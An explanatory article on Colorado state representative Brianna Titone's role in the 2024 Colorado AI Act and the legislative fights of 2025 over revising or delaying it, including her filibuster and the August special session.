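# Brianna Titone and the Colorado AI Act, 2024 to 2026

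## The 2024 law and Titone's part in passing it

Brianna Titone is a Democratic member of the Colorado House of Representatives. In 2024 she was one of three prime sponsors (the legislators who carry a bill through a chamber) of Senate Bill 24-205, now usually called the Colorado AI Act. It was the first broad state law in the United States on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The legislature postponed that date and later replaced the law. The radio station 710 KNUS reported in *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* that the original law never took effect.

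Titone has represented District 27, which includes Arvada, since January 2019. Before politics, she worked as a geologist, a mining consultant and a software developer. She has a master's degree in information and communications technology from the University of Denver. She is serving her fourth and last term under Colorado's term limits.

### How the law worked

The act regulated uses of AI rather than the technology in general, and it was based on the concept of a "consequential decision". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as a decision that materially affects whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on what terms, in any of eight areas: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

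An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. It was a substantial factor if its output assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. Any score, prediction or recommendation that someone used as a basis for deciding would count. A recruiter who personally makes every hiring choice, but works from an AI ranking of the résumés, would be using a high-risk system. The act excluded software for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded many everyday tools, including spreadsheets, spam filters and chatbots with a suitable use policy, unless someone used them to make or substantially shape a consequential decision.

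The act targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of race, sex, age, disability, limited English or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" extended the definition to unintentional discrimination. Developers, the companies that build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, the companies that use it on people, both had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Under this standard, which comes from negligence law, a biased result would not by itself put a company in breach if the company had taken sensible precautions. A company that followed the act's specific requirements and the attorney general's rules gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which left the attorney general to prove otherwise.

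Most of the specific requirements for developers concerned documentation. A developer had to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, an account of how the developer had tested it for bias, and whatever else they needed to assess the system. It also had to publish a statement on the kinds of high-risk systems it sold. If it learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

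Deployers had more duties. Each needed a risk management programme, judged against published standards such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Each had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, repeat it at least once a year and after any substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the system. A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the programme, the assessment and the public statement if it did not train the system on its own data and met other conditions, but it still had to give notices and appeals to the people affected.

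Ordinary residents would have seen the law through those notices and appeals. Suppose a landlord uses AI software to score rental applications. Before deciding, the landlord would have to tell the applicant that it was using the system, what the system was for and whom to contact. If it rejected the application, the landlord would have to give the main reasons, including how much the AI output had contributed and what data the system had used. The applicant could then correct any wrong personal data and appeal the rejection, even without any sign of discrimination. A human would review the appeal where technically feasible.

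Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and individuals could not sue under it. Bedayn (2024) reported in the Associated Press story *Colorado becomes first state to try to regulate AI's hidden role* that AI companies had pushed for that limit. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation. A company had a defence if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised risk framework.

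### Four weeks in the legislature

The bill originated partly outside Colorado, and not with Titone. From the summer of 2023, James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led a working group on AI with lawmakers from nearly thirty states. Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Colorado Senate majority leader, sat on its steering committee. The two senators then coordinated their drafting, according to Byte Back, a legal blog on privacy, and the bill Rodriguez introduced on 10 April 2024 largely tracked Maroney's. They wanted the near-identical bills to give other states, and perhaps Congress, a common model.

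The bill had four weeks to pass before the session was due to end on 8 May. When it had its first hearing, on 24 April, The Colorado Sun described Rodriguez as the "sole sponsor". The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 3–2. Along the way, according to Byte Back, the drafters narrowed it by dropping a section on general-purpose AI models and removing criminal justice remedies and "essential goods or services" from the list of consequential decisions. The full Senate passed the bill 23–11 on 3 May, and it reached the House the same day.

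Titone and Manny Rutinel, a Democrat from Commerce City, carried the bill from there, with five days left. They presented it to a House committee on the evening of 4 May. The official record of the hearing, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024), lists seventeen witnesses, only one of whom testified in support. Eleven wanted amendments, among them the industry group TechNet, the state's bankers and the ACLU of Colorado. The four opponents included the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation. Titone explained one amendment, which the committee adopted without objection, and Rutinel explained another. The committee then voted 7–4 to advance the bill.

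Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto, and Maroney's bill died on 7 May without a vote in the state House. That left Rodriguez to choose between dropping his own bill and making Colorado the only state with such a law. The Sum & Substance, a business news site, reports in *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* that he pressed on although Polis's administration, among others, had wanted a task force instead.

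The House passed the bill on 8 May, the last day of the session. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the official tally as 41 to 22, with two members not voting. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists 39 Democrats and 2 Republicans in favour, 6 Democrats and 16 Republicans against, and one member of each party absent. The Senate accepted the House's changes that day and passed the final version 28 to 7.

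LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2024) lists Rodriguez, Rutinel and Titone equally as primary sponsors, but Rodriguez had the largest part in the law. He drafted the bill with Maroney, introduced it alone and decided to go on without Connecticut. Press accounts treat it as his. Pluribus News's *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* describes him as "shepherding" the legislation and does not mention Titone, and his own caucus announced the Senate vote as approval of "Rodriguez's bill". Titone's formal part was to get the bill through the House, which she did in five days. She had a larger role afterwards, when she defended the law in public and became vice-chair of the state task force that was to propose changes to it.

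### Titone's case for the law

Titone's main argument was that AI systems were already making important decisions about people who had no way to know or object. She told Colorado's public radio network in June 2024 that whether someone "get[s] fired or hired, could be up to an AI algorithm", in a story that Michigan Public also ran as *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness*. To show how arbitrary the results could be, she described AI tools that favoured people for their names or hobbies, such as someone called Jared who had played lacrosse.

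Titone's fullest example was a worker who is fired by "an AI process" and thinks the dismissal makes no sense. Under the law, she said, that worker could go to the attorney general's office and ask for someone "to intervene and to double check" that the process had not been biased. Her example fairly describes the law's purpose but somewhat overstates the protection it provided. The worker's guaranteed remedy was an appeal to the employer. The attorney general could demand the employer's impact assessment and bring a case, but the act did not require the office to take up an individual complaint, and the worker could not sue under the act. Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out the lack of a right to sue in the same story and said that many unions and civil society groups doubted the law had "enough teeth".

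Titone also argued that the rules would be good for the industry. In the sponsors' press release of 4 June, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), she said high standards would foster "an environment of trust and innovation" and protect the whole field's reputation from badly made systems. She offered no evidence for this, and little existed in mid-2024, since no other state had tried such a law. The sponsors had won over at least one critic. In the same release, Kjersten Forseth, who had testified against the bill for the AFL-CIO a month earlier, praised it as a framework that "promotes equity and transparency".

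By the autumn Titone was mostly answering objections. In an interview for Denver7's *Colorado's new artificial intelligence law will likely undergo changes before taking effect*, she returned to hiring. She said an AI process would probably read an applicant's résumé and recommend whom to hire, and that bias at that stage "can cause you to not get a job". She also said she agreed with Polis and others who wanted federal rules, but Polis wanted federal law to pre-empt the states so that companies would face one set of obligations, while she wanted Congress to look at Colorado's example and "follow suit". She did not expect this to happen quickly, saying that Congress "talks a lot" but seldom acts in a timely way.

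### The governor's reservations and the first objections

Polis, who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed the bill "with reservations" and explained them in a letter to legislators. He objected that the law created a "complex compliance regime" with only narrow exceptions for small deployers, and that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He also questioned its basic design. In a passage reproduced in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024), he wrote that anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked the legislature to reconsider this approach before the law took effect.

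This was Polis's most fundamental objection, and it was only partly right. The act did define algorithmic discrimination by its results, but the companies' duty was one of care, which they could meet by taking reasonable precautions. Liability without intent was not new either. Federal employment law has covered practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The Colorado act added an obligation to look for such effects in advance and to document the search.

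Industry groups first complained about how quickly the bill had moved. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis the day before he signed it that the process had been "rushed", according to The Colorado Sun (2024). It argued that the definition of AI could cover all software, and that people would appeal any decision they disliked because they could not tell which ones were discriminatory. The association had read the text on appeals correctly, but its complaint about the definition was weaker because most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems.

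Small AI companies worried instead about liability for what other people did with their products. Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of the Denver company Thumper.ai, feared that a bank or an employer would misuse a general-purpose tool and that his company would be blamed. The act limited a developer's duty of care to a system's "intended and contracted uses", which gave him some protection but might not have reassured a start-up without lawyers very much. Eli Wood, who runs a small software firm, told senators that companies like his build on open-source models and could be held responsible for bias they had inherited. But the industry was not united. Workday, a large vendor of human resources software, congratulated Polis on signing the law and called it "a critical first step".

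The sponsors answered nearly all of this by saying there was time to make changes. Rodriguez had told the Senate committee in April that legislators would have "another year to come back and do tweaks". In the autumn, Titone said the sponsors had "left plenty of room" for discussion and fixes when they wrote the bill, and that the task force would use it. Polis, too, had told reporters before he signed the bill that the delay left "ample time" for improvements.

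Sixteen industry groups rejected that reasoning a week after the signing. In a joint letter to Polis, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), they welcomed further talks but wrote that a later start "will not minimize the risks" to Colorado businesses, and that the attorney general's power to write rules made planning even harder. There was also less time than there appeared to be, because Colorado's legislature sits in regular session only from January to mid-May. The almost two years before February 2026 included only one full session, in 2025, and the task force's recommendations were not due until 1 February of that year, after the session had begun.

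## Spring 2025: a failed revision and the speech that stopped a delay

The sponsors had given assurances that there was time to change the law, and in 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez promised in a joint letter to revise it. Polis later described this promise in an executive order, printed in the Colorado House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025), as a "shared commitment to ensuring this AI law works for Colorado". A task force that included legislators, technology executives and consumer advocates was to work out the details. LegiScan lists Titone as the only House prime sponsor of House Bill 24-1468, concerning the task force, which Polis signed on 6 June 2024. Rodriguez chaired the task force and Titone was vice-chair.

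Few people involved thought the 2024 law should stay unchanged. Polis claimed in his order that there was "widespread agreement that changes need to be made", and Titone accepted that the rules needed updating. But The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the task force found little common ground on what to change, and that its two sides did not even agree on what the law would do. Technology companies saw it as a disclosure law that would burden small businesses. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO argued that AI was already affecting workers and consumers, who could not find out when or how because "the companies will not tell us". By May 2025 the two sides had still not settled how to define a consequential decision, how much work an appeal should require of a company, or how long a company should have to fix a violation.

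### The revision that Rodriguez shelved

On 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended, Rodriguez and Titone introduced Senate Bill 25-318, their own revision of the 2024 law. The bill would have loosened that law considerably, although Titone would defend the law in the last hours of the session. According to *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the bill would have removed the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with requirements on impact assessments and reporting. The duty of care was the part of the 2024 law that required more than paperwork, so removing it would have brought the act much closer to the disclosure law that the companies said it already was.

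As introduced, the bill also put off the most demanding parts of the law until 2027 and gave some small businesses until 2029. It exempted companies with fewer than a hundred workers, up from fifty. It also gave companies a right to cure, meaning time to fix an alleged violation before facing enforcement, although The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) put that period at just seven days. The 2024 law had no such period, only a defence for companies that had found and fixed a problem themselves.

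One change seemed to widen the law. Jenifer Waller, the president of the Colorado Bankers Association, said the revised definition of a consequential decision now covered the denial of "a good or service". In her reading, a bank would have to notify a customer every time its software blocked a card payment as suspected fraud. The bill exempted anti-fraud systems unless they made consequential decisions, so the wider definition could have cancelled the exemption. Her objection helps to explain why an industry that wanted a softer law did not accept this bill.

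The bill had its only hearing on 5 May, before the Senate's business committee. None of the nine witnesses supported it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists five opponents, four speaking for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, the bankers and another industry group wanted amendments, and Forseth was neutral. She told the senators that the sponsors had given the industry "90% of what they wanted" and that its members still could not agree with one another. Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology firm Honor and a member of the task force, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch".

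Rodriguez had brought a replacement text. He planned for the law to start on 14 April 2026, about ten weeks after the existing date, according to The Colorado Sun. The technology association wanted a delay to the end of that year. Rodriguez asked its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, who had served on the task force, whether the bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, the association would have asked for amendments instead of opposing it. Rodriguez then moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, which is how a Colorado committee rejects a bill, and the committee agreed by 5 votes to 2. He said he had made "a good faith effort" but that neither side was happy with the result. The stricter law was therefore still due to take effect for the companies on 1 February 2026.

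### A delay attached to another bill

Polis appeared not to have expected this. Later that day, he and Weiser sent legislators a letter asking them to postpone the law until January 2027. Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet, and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed it. All six were Democrats, and Bennet and Weiser were both running to succeed Polis as governor. Weiser's signature mattered most in practice because his office would have to write and enforce the law's detailed rules. Rodriguez, who had signed the 2024 letter with Polis and Weiser, did not sign this one.

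By then it was too late for a new bill, so supporters of a delay needed one already moving through the legislature. In Colorado a bill needs two votes in each chamber, on separate days. Members debate and amend it at second reading and hold the final vote at third reading. The session was due to end on Wednesday 7 May, so any bill still waiting for second reading in the House had to pass that stage by midnight on Tuesday.

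They chose the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-322* (2025), whose House sponsor was Shannon Bird, a Democrat from Westminster. The bill began as a proposal to exempt some information technology equipment from the state's right-to-repair law. By the time it reached the House, it dealt only with the attorney general's role in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side demands evidence from the other. The bill appealed to them because its original title referred to "the management of consumer protection claims by the attorney general". A Colorado bill may cover only one subject, which its title must express. The AI law was a consumer protection law that only the attorney general could enforce, so it could plausibly fit under that title. But the Senate had since narrowed the title to discovery requests, and anyone adding the AI law would first have to widen it again.

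Titone had moved at 4:28 that same afternoon to send the bill from the House Finance Committee to the full House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). She had no reason to object then, because the bill still contained nothing about AI.

Reports disagree about who proposed the delay. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) credits Bird, while The Sum & Substance names William Lindstedt, another Democrat. Lindstedt proposed it, according to the official text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025), which has his name at the top. Bird spoke in support, according to a Denver Post story that Government Technology also ran as *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025).

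Lindstedt's amendment restored the bill's broad title and moved nearly every duty in the AI law from 1 February 2026 to 1 January 2027. The only duty to keep its original date required companies to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system. The amendment expanded this duty, so companies would also have to disclose when the system was the "principal basis" for a consequential decision.

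The amendment kept the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments in the law but delayed them by eleven months. Titone's own bill was weaker on paper than the law Lindstedt wanted to postpone, because it would have permanently removed that duty, and as introduced it also had a 2027 start date. On 6 May she opposed delaying the law without an agreement on what would follow.

### The night of 6 May

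At about 10:20 pm, while a Democrat held the floor, the House majority leader, Monica Duran, obtained a one-hour limit on debate. House leaders usually reserve that measure for partisan bills on which Republicans are making long speeches, according to Government Technology.

The House was sitting as a "committee of the whole", in which all members debate and amend bills as one large committee. Titone talked for most of the hour. She offered an amendment to start the law on 14 April 2026, the date Rodriguez had planned to propose the day before, and lost. Yara Zokaie, a Democrat from Fort Collins, succeeded with an amendment that replaced the bill's "safety clause" with a "petition clause". A safety clause lets a law take effect at once and protects it from a referendum. A petition clause makes a law wait until ninety days after the session, and during that time opponents can collect signatures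 to force a public vote. Critics of the delay could have used this process to challenge it if it had passed.

The debate ended after 11:30 pm, and the committee approved the bill, including Lindstedt's delay, on a voice vote. The full House still had to adopt the committee's report, the formal account of its decisions, and members could try to reverse a decision by amending the report. Duran tried to prevent this by "calling the question", a motion to stop debate and vote immediately. The House rejected her motion by 34 votes to 30 (Colorado General Assembly, *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure*, 2025).

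Zokaie then moved to amend the report to show that the bill had "lost", in the words of the Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2025). The House refused by 46 votes to 18. A second amendment failed by 52 to 12 at 11:52 pm, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025). Titone had been speaking on a third for at most about seven minutes when Duran interrupted her at 11:59 and asked to carry the remaining business over to Wednesday. The bill had not completed second reading, so it and the proposed delay failed.

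The 46–18 vote is the closest thing on record to a test of the delay itself. Members were deciding on the whole bill, but the vote suggests that Titone was well short of a majority. FastDemocracy's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) shows that Rutinel, the other House sponsor of the 2024 law, voted with her and Zokaie. Oddly, so did Duran, who had just tried to hurry the bill through. At least fifteen of the 34 members who had refused to cut off debate did not then support killing the bill. Whatever their reasons, they gave Titone the time she needed to stop a delay that most of the House seemed ready to pass.

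On Wednesday House Republicans protested the way the leadership had cut Titone off, which they called "a hostile eviction". They did not object to the filibuster itself. The speaker, Julie McCluskie, said she would not normally have interrupted a member but that the whole session had been at risk. She said that if the House had adjourned even one minute after midnight, it would have been adjourning on its final day, ending the session with more than a dozen bills unfinished. She had consulted the legislature's lawyers before acting. The House voted 63–1 to print the protest in its journal.

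### Whether companies needed more time

Lindstedt argued that legislators had failed to get the law right that year and needed longer "so people don't lose their jobs". He said he had heard the same from school districts, businesses, universities and Colorado's members of Congress. Some companies had told legislators that the rules could force them to move operations out of state. Saunders pointed out that Colorado was still the only state with such a law. The governors of California and Virginia had vetoed similar bills, and other states had shelved theirs. Reports of the debate don't estimate how many jobs were at stake.

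The industry's more specific complaints were about the text. TechNet and others wanted a clearer definition of a consequential decision, so that companies could tell which of their systems the law covered, and narrower appeals, so that companies would not have to answer every complaint in detail. They also wanted more than the seven days that Rodriguez's bill had allowed for fixing violations. These requests were reasonable, but they were reasons to amend the law, and Lindstedt's proposal left the definition and the appeals unchanged. It would have helped only if the two sides used the extra months to reach the agreement they had failed to reach for a year.

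Titone did not believe they would. Companies had "had a lot of time already" to work out how to comply, she told The Sum & Substance, and technology leaders had started calling legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez killed his bill. If legislators kept giving them "more and more time, they're going to try to repeal the law", she said, because repeal would be profitable. She wanted to keep the February date, negotiate through the summer and autumn, and have a new bill ready when the legislature returned in January. She suggested the task force could start meeting again.

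She argued that a company facing a fixed date has a reason to accept a compromise, while one that expects another postponement can wait for better terms. The events of that week partly support this. The technology association had taken part in the task force and had known the text of the law for a year, yet it turned down a bill that removed the law's central duty. IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in Senate Bill 25-322 in the hours before the House debated it. This is some evidence of a late industry push, though IBM and Motorola could have been following the bill for its original provisions on equipment repair.

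But she was too hard on the companies about how much time they had had. The attorney general had not yet written the detailed rules, so even willing companies could not know everything they would have to do. The sponsors had released their revision only a week before the committee heard it. Her own timetable was also very tight. The 2026 session would open on 14 January, eighteen days before the law took effect, and companies would have spent the preceding months preparing for requirements that the sponsors intended to change. Her failed amendment would have eased this by giving legislators three months of the session to finish revising the law.

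Nobody was openly asking for repeal at that point. Polis and the others who signed the letter of 5 May called for a "balanced, future-ready framework", and Lindstedt's amendment kept the 2024 law's duties on the books. Titone was predicting what companies would do with a delay, and because she stopped this one, her prediction was not tested at the time. Lindstedt had also predicted that without a delay, legislators could be back at the Capitol before the end of the year. On 6 August Polis called them into a special session, with the AI law on the agenda.

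## August 2025: the AI Sunshine Act and Titone's break with her own bill

In the weeks after Titone's filibuster, the most serious threat to the Colorado law came from Congress. On 22 May the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican package of tax and spending cuts. One clause would have barred states from regulating AI models or automated decision systems for ten years, blocking the Colorado law before it took effect.

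Titone called the idea of a ten-year ban "crazy", according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). She argued that states often try out policies that other states and the federal government later copy. If they could not be "laboratories of democracy" for something "potentially this dangerous", she said, "we have a real problem on our hands". In an email to States Newsroom, whose story the Kiowa County Press also ran, she wrote that ten years was "astronomical" for a technology developing so quickly and would expose people to "situations we haven't yet conceived of".

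The ban divided Democrats who had jointly asked for a delay in May. Polis supported pre-empting state laws for several years, though his office said he would prefer fewer than ten. Weiser and 39 other attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. The Colorado Technology Association backed the full ten years, according to Denver7's *Colorado's artificial intelligence law faces uncertain future*, but asked the state only for a delay to 2027. Titone told the station that the industry was "more interested in trying to get the law to go away altogether". This fairly described the association's position, since a ten-year ban would have had nearly the same effect as repeal. Faegre Drinker's *States Stay in the Driver's Seat* (2025) reports that the US Senate voted to remove the clause on 1 July, by 99 to 1 according to the Center for American Progress.

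The rest of the package became law on 4 July and created a deficit in Colorado's budget, because the state taxes people and companies on their federal taxable income. In his order calling the special session, *Call for the First Extraordinary Session of the Seventy-Fifth General Assembly* (2025), Polis put the deficit at $783 million, which news reports usually rounded to $750 million. He added the AI law to the agenda because, he said, it would cost state agencies nearly $5 million a year and be expensive for local governments and businesses.

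Five million dollars was less than 1% of the gap, so the budget does not really explain why the AI law was on the agenda. Polis had wanted to change the law since he signed it, and its start date was less than six months away. In May he had said he would not call legislators back for the AI law alone but would include it in any special session needed for other reasons.

Rodriguez, who controlled the Senate calendar, did not want the debate. He told Axios that it would be "distracting" and too "messy" for a short session, and that he now believed his opponents wanted "to kill my policy" (*Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session*, 2025). Polis replied that it was important to make changes "sooner rather than later".

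### What the Sunshine Act would have changed

On 20 August, the day before the session opened, Rodriguez and Titone presented the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act, Senate Bill 25B-004. Jennifer Bacon, a Denver Democrat, was the other House sponsor. The bill would have repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with a shorter one, and more than fifty civil society groups supported it, according to Government Technology. In the ACLU of Colorado's announcement, Titone said "poll after poll after poll" showed that the public wanted legislators to act, but she did not name one there.

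The bill applied to the same eight areas of life as the 2024 law. Its text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency*, contains four main sets of duties and rights. Take an employer that uses software to rank job applicants:

- **Notice.** Before using the software, the employer would have to tell each applicant about it in plain language. The notice would name the developer, the product and its version, and say at what stage the employer would use it.
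- **Explanation.** Within thirty days of using it, the employer would have to list the types and sources of personal information that the system had used or inferred. It would also have to list the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced the result for that applicant.
- **Access and correction.** The applicant could see this information and correct anything inaccurate.
- **Information from the developer.** The developer would have to tell the employer whether foreseeable uses or misuses of the system risked breaking the state's consumer protection or anti-discrimination laws, and what it had done to reduce those risks.

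In return, the sponsors gave up most of the 2024 law's preventive duties. The bill dropped the duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, complete yearly impact assessments and report discrimination to the attorney general. It also dropped the right to appeal to a human, the 2024 law's main remedy for individuals, so a rejected applicant could correct a mistake in the data but could not require anyone to reconsider the decision.

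In other ways the bill was broader. The 2024 law applied to systems that were at least a "substantial factor" in a decision, while the new bill applied to any system that informed or influenced one. Employers would also have had to give the explanation to everyone affected, including the people they hired. Adam Burrows of the Colorado Independent AI Coalition, a group of small companies, complained that the bill widened the definition of AI, and the text did widen it.

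The most contested part was joint and several liability. Colorado normally makes each defendant in a civil case pay only for its own share of the fault. Under the bill, if an employer's use of the software led to a violation of the law, the employer and the developer could each have been liable for the whole harm. To avoid this liability, the developer would have had to prove that the employer had misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically forbidden it.

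The bill gave individuals no right to sue over its own notice and disclosure rules. But the shared liability applied to violations of any law, including laws that already let people sue. A developer might therefore have had to pay for discrimination by one of its customers.

Titone believed the existing rules put responsibility on the wrong company. She told Governing (*Inside the Controversy Over Colorado's AI Law*, 2025) that when a tool discriminated, state law held deployers responsible, not the developers who made it. Large developers therefore had little reason to want a change. Her supporters argued that shared liability would encourage developers to work with their customers against bias.

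This argument is persuasive where the fault lies in the product, because a landlord or small employer usually cannot inspect a vendor's model. It is weaker where the bias comes from the deployer's own data or use of the system, so the exception for misuse was important. The bill also kept deployers liable, so a small employer that had bought a faulty product could still have had to pay for all the harm if the developer could not.

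### The rival bills

William Lindstedt and Michael Carter, an Aurora Democrat, also thought the 2024 law required too much of deployers. Lindstedt called it a "real heavy-handed model, especially for deployers". Titone and Rodriguez wanted developers to share the responsibility, but Lindstedt and Carter wanted to reduce the obligations of both developers and deployers.

Their House Bill 25B-1008 would have repealed the 2024 requirements. From January 2027, AI systems would have had to disclose their "non-human nature", according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of 'non-human' nature*. A deployer that turned someone down would have had to name the system and its developer, but not explain the result. The bill would also have confirmed that the state's consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws applied to AI, and let the attorney general write rules.

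Andrew Wood of TechNet called it "a big step in the right direction", and officials from Polis's administration testified that it "strikes the right balance". The Colorado AFL-CIO described it as "a mirage of consumer protection", according to TSS Colorado's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025).

The sponsors had some basis for saying they were protecting consumers, since the disclosures would have been useful and the attorney general's rules might have added more. But companies already had to obey anti-discrimination law when they used AI. A rejected applicant's difficulty was finding out what the system had done, and the bill offered little help with that.

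Republican Senator Mark Baisley proposed a simpler repeal. His Senate Bill 25B-008 would have removed the 2024 requirements and affirmed that existing consumer protections applied whatever technology a company used. A Senate committee rejected it 3–2 on the first day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). The same day, Republican Representative Ron Weinberg withdrew a fourth bill, which would have narrowed the 2024 law and delayed it until August 2027.

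### From two rewrites to one delay

The Sunshine Act had far more support at its first hearing, on Thursday 21 August, than the sponsors' two earlier bills. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 45 witnesses: 26 in favour, 14 who wanted amendments, 3 against and 2 neutral. Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO, who had not supported either earlier bill at its hearing, spoke in favour of this one.

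The companies were less satisfied. Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association called the list of twenty characteristics "technically infeasible" and especially hard on small businesses. Rodriguez limited that requirement to consequential decisions and exempted school districts, local governments and other public agencies from the disclosures, though people could still request the information from those agencies under the state's open records law. The Senate business committee then approved the amended bill 4–3 on party lines. A House committee approved the Lindstedt–Carter bill 8–5, with five Republicans and three Democrats in favour.

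On Friday 22 August, the House Appropriations Committee amended the Lindstedt–Carter bill so that it would only delay the 2024 law until October 2026. Lindstedt said a special session was too short for a proper discussion. Carter, who sat on the Aurora school board, said Aurora's schools had estimated that complying with the 2024 law would cost them $1.5 million.

Titone proposed May 2026 instead, as Wilson reported in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*, which would have allowed time for negotiations and most of a regular session. She said October was "just too much slack" and that a negotiator with too much slack would "cut the rope and run away". In May she had opposed a longer delay for much the same reason. The committee kept October. The Sunshine Act had been due for its own committee vote that day but stalled.

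The AI bills moved forward again on Sunday 24 August, after the House had spent much of Saturday on tax bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the Sunshine Act 4–3. Judy Amabile, a Democrat who was also a Senate sponsor of the rival bill, voted no. Meanwhile, the House gave preliminary approval to the rival bill, which by then would only delay the AI Act until October. The House adopted the report on that approval 44–18. The House journal shows that Titone and every other Democrat voted yes, but it does not give members' reasons. The rival bill never received a final vote.

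That night, leading Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal on the Sunshine Act. The deal would have simplified the disclosures, kept the right to correct data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability, according to Wilson's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*. Simon's *Colorado's AI Act* reports that Rodriguez had also dropped the list of twenty characteristics and offered a three-month delay. Consumer groups, unions, educators and some businesses accepted the framework.

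By the morning of Monday 25 August, the deal was collapsing, mainly over liability. Simon, a lawyer sympathetic to the 2024 law, writes that Rodriguez had removed the protections for developers during the Senate debate, then tried to save the deal by withdrawing the liability amendment. If so, the terms had become much harsher for developers just as they were being asked to agree. Other accounts do not mention this change, and Governing describes a liability rule that covered systems used as designed, so it is unclear exactly which terms the companies rejected. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said only that the deal "fell short".

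Rodriguez told the Senate that his coalition had reached a deal "less than 24 hours ago" and that the technology industry had undone it overnight (Brumer and Wilson, 2025, *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor*). He said that the industry "would rather return to SB24-205", the law it had spent more than a year criticising. He then replaced the whole bill with one that only delayed that law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) changes "February 1, 2026" to "June 30, 2026" throughout and leaves the 2024 law's duties unchanged. The new date was the latest that the bill's title allowed.

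The companies had reasons to prefer a delay, though Rodriguez made their choice sound strange. A delay gave them another legislative session to change the law. The Sunshine Act would have reduced paperwork, but unlike the 2024 law, it would also have exposed developers to private lawsuits over their customers' violations. A large software company with many customers probably had more to lose from those lawsuits than to gain from less paperwork.

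### Titone withdraws her name

Titone had her name removed as a prime sponsor on Monday, before the bill was introduced in the House, leaving Bacon as its only prime sponsor there. That evening, Titone voted against it in the House Appropriations Committee. She voted no again when the full House gave the bill preliminary approval.

On 26 August she urged members to reject the bill, but the House passed it 48–14. Titone voted no, along with eleven other Democrats and two Republicans, according to the roll call. The eleven included Rutinel, so both House sponsors of the 2024 law opposed a delay written by the law's Senate sponsor. The Senate vote was 29–3, with only Democrats against, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Polis signed the bill on 28 August.

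"I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," Titone told The Colorado Sun. She said the large technology companies "do not want compromise, they do not want any liability". She also praised everyone's efforts and said the negotiators had come closer to a deal than ever before.

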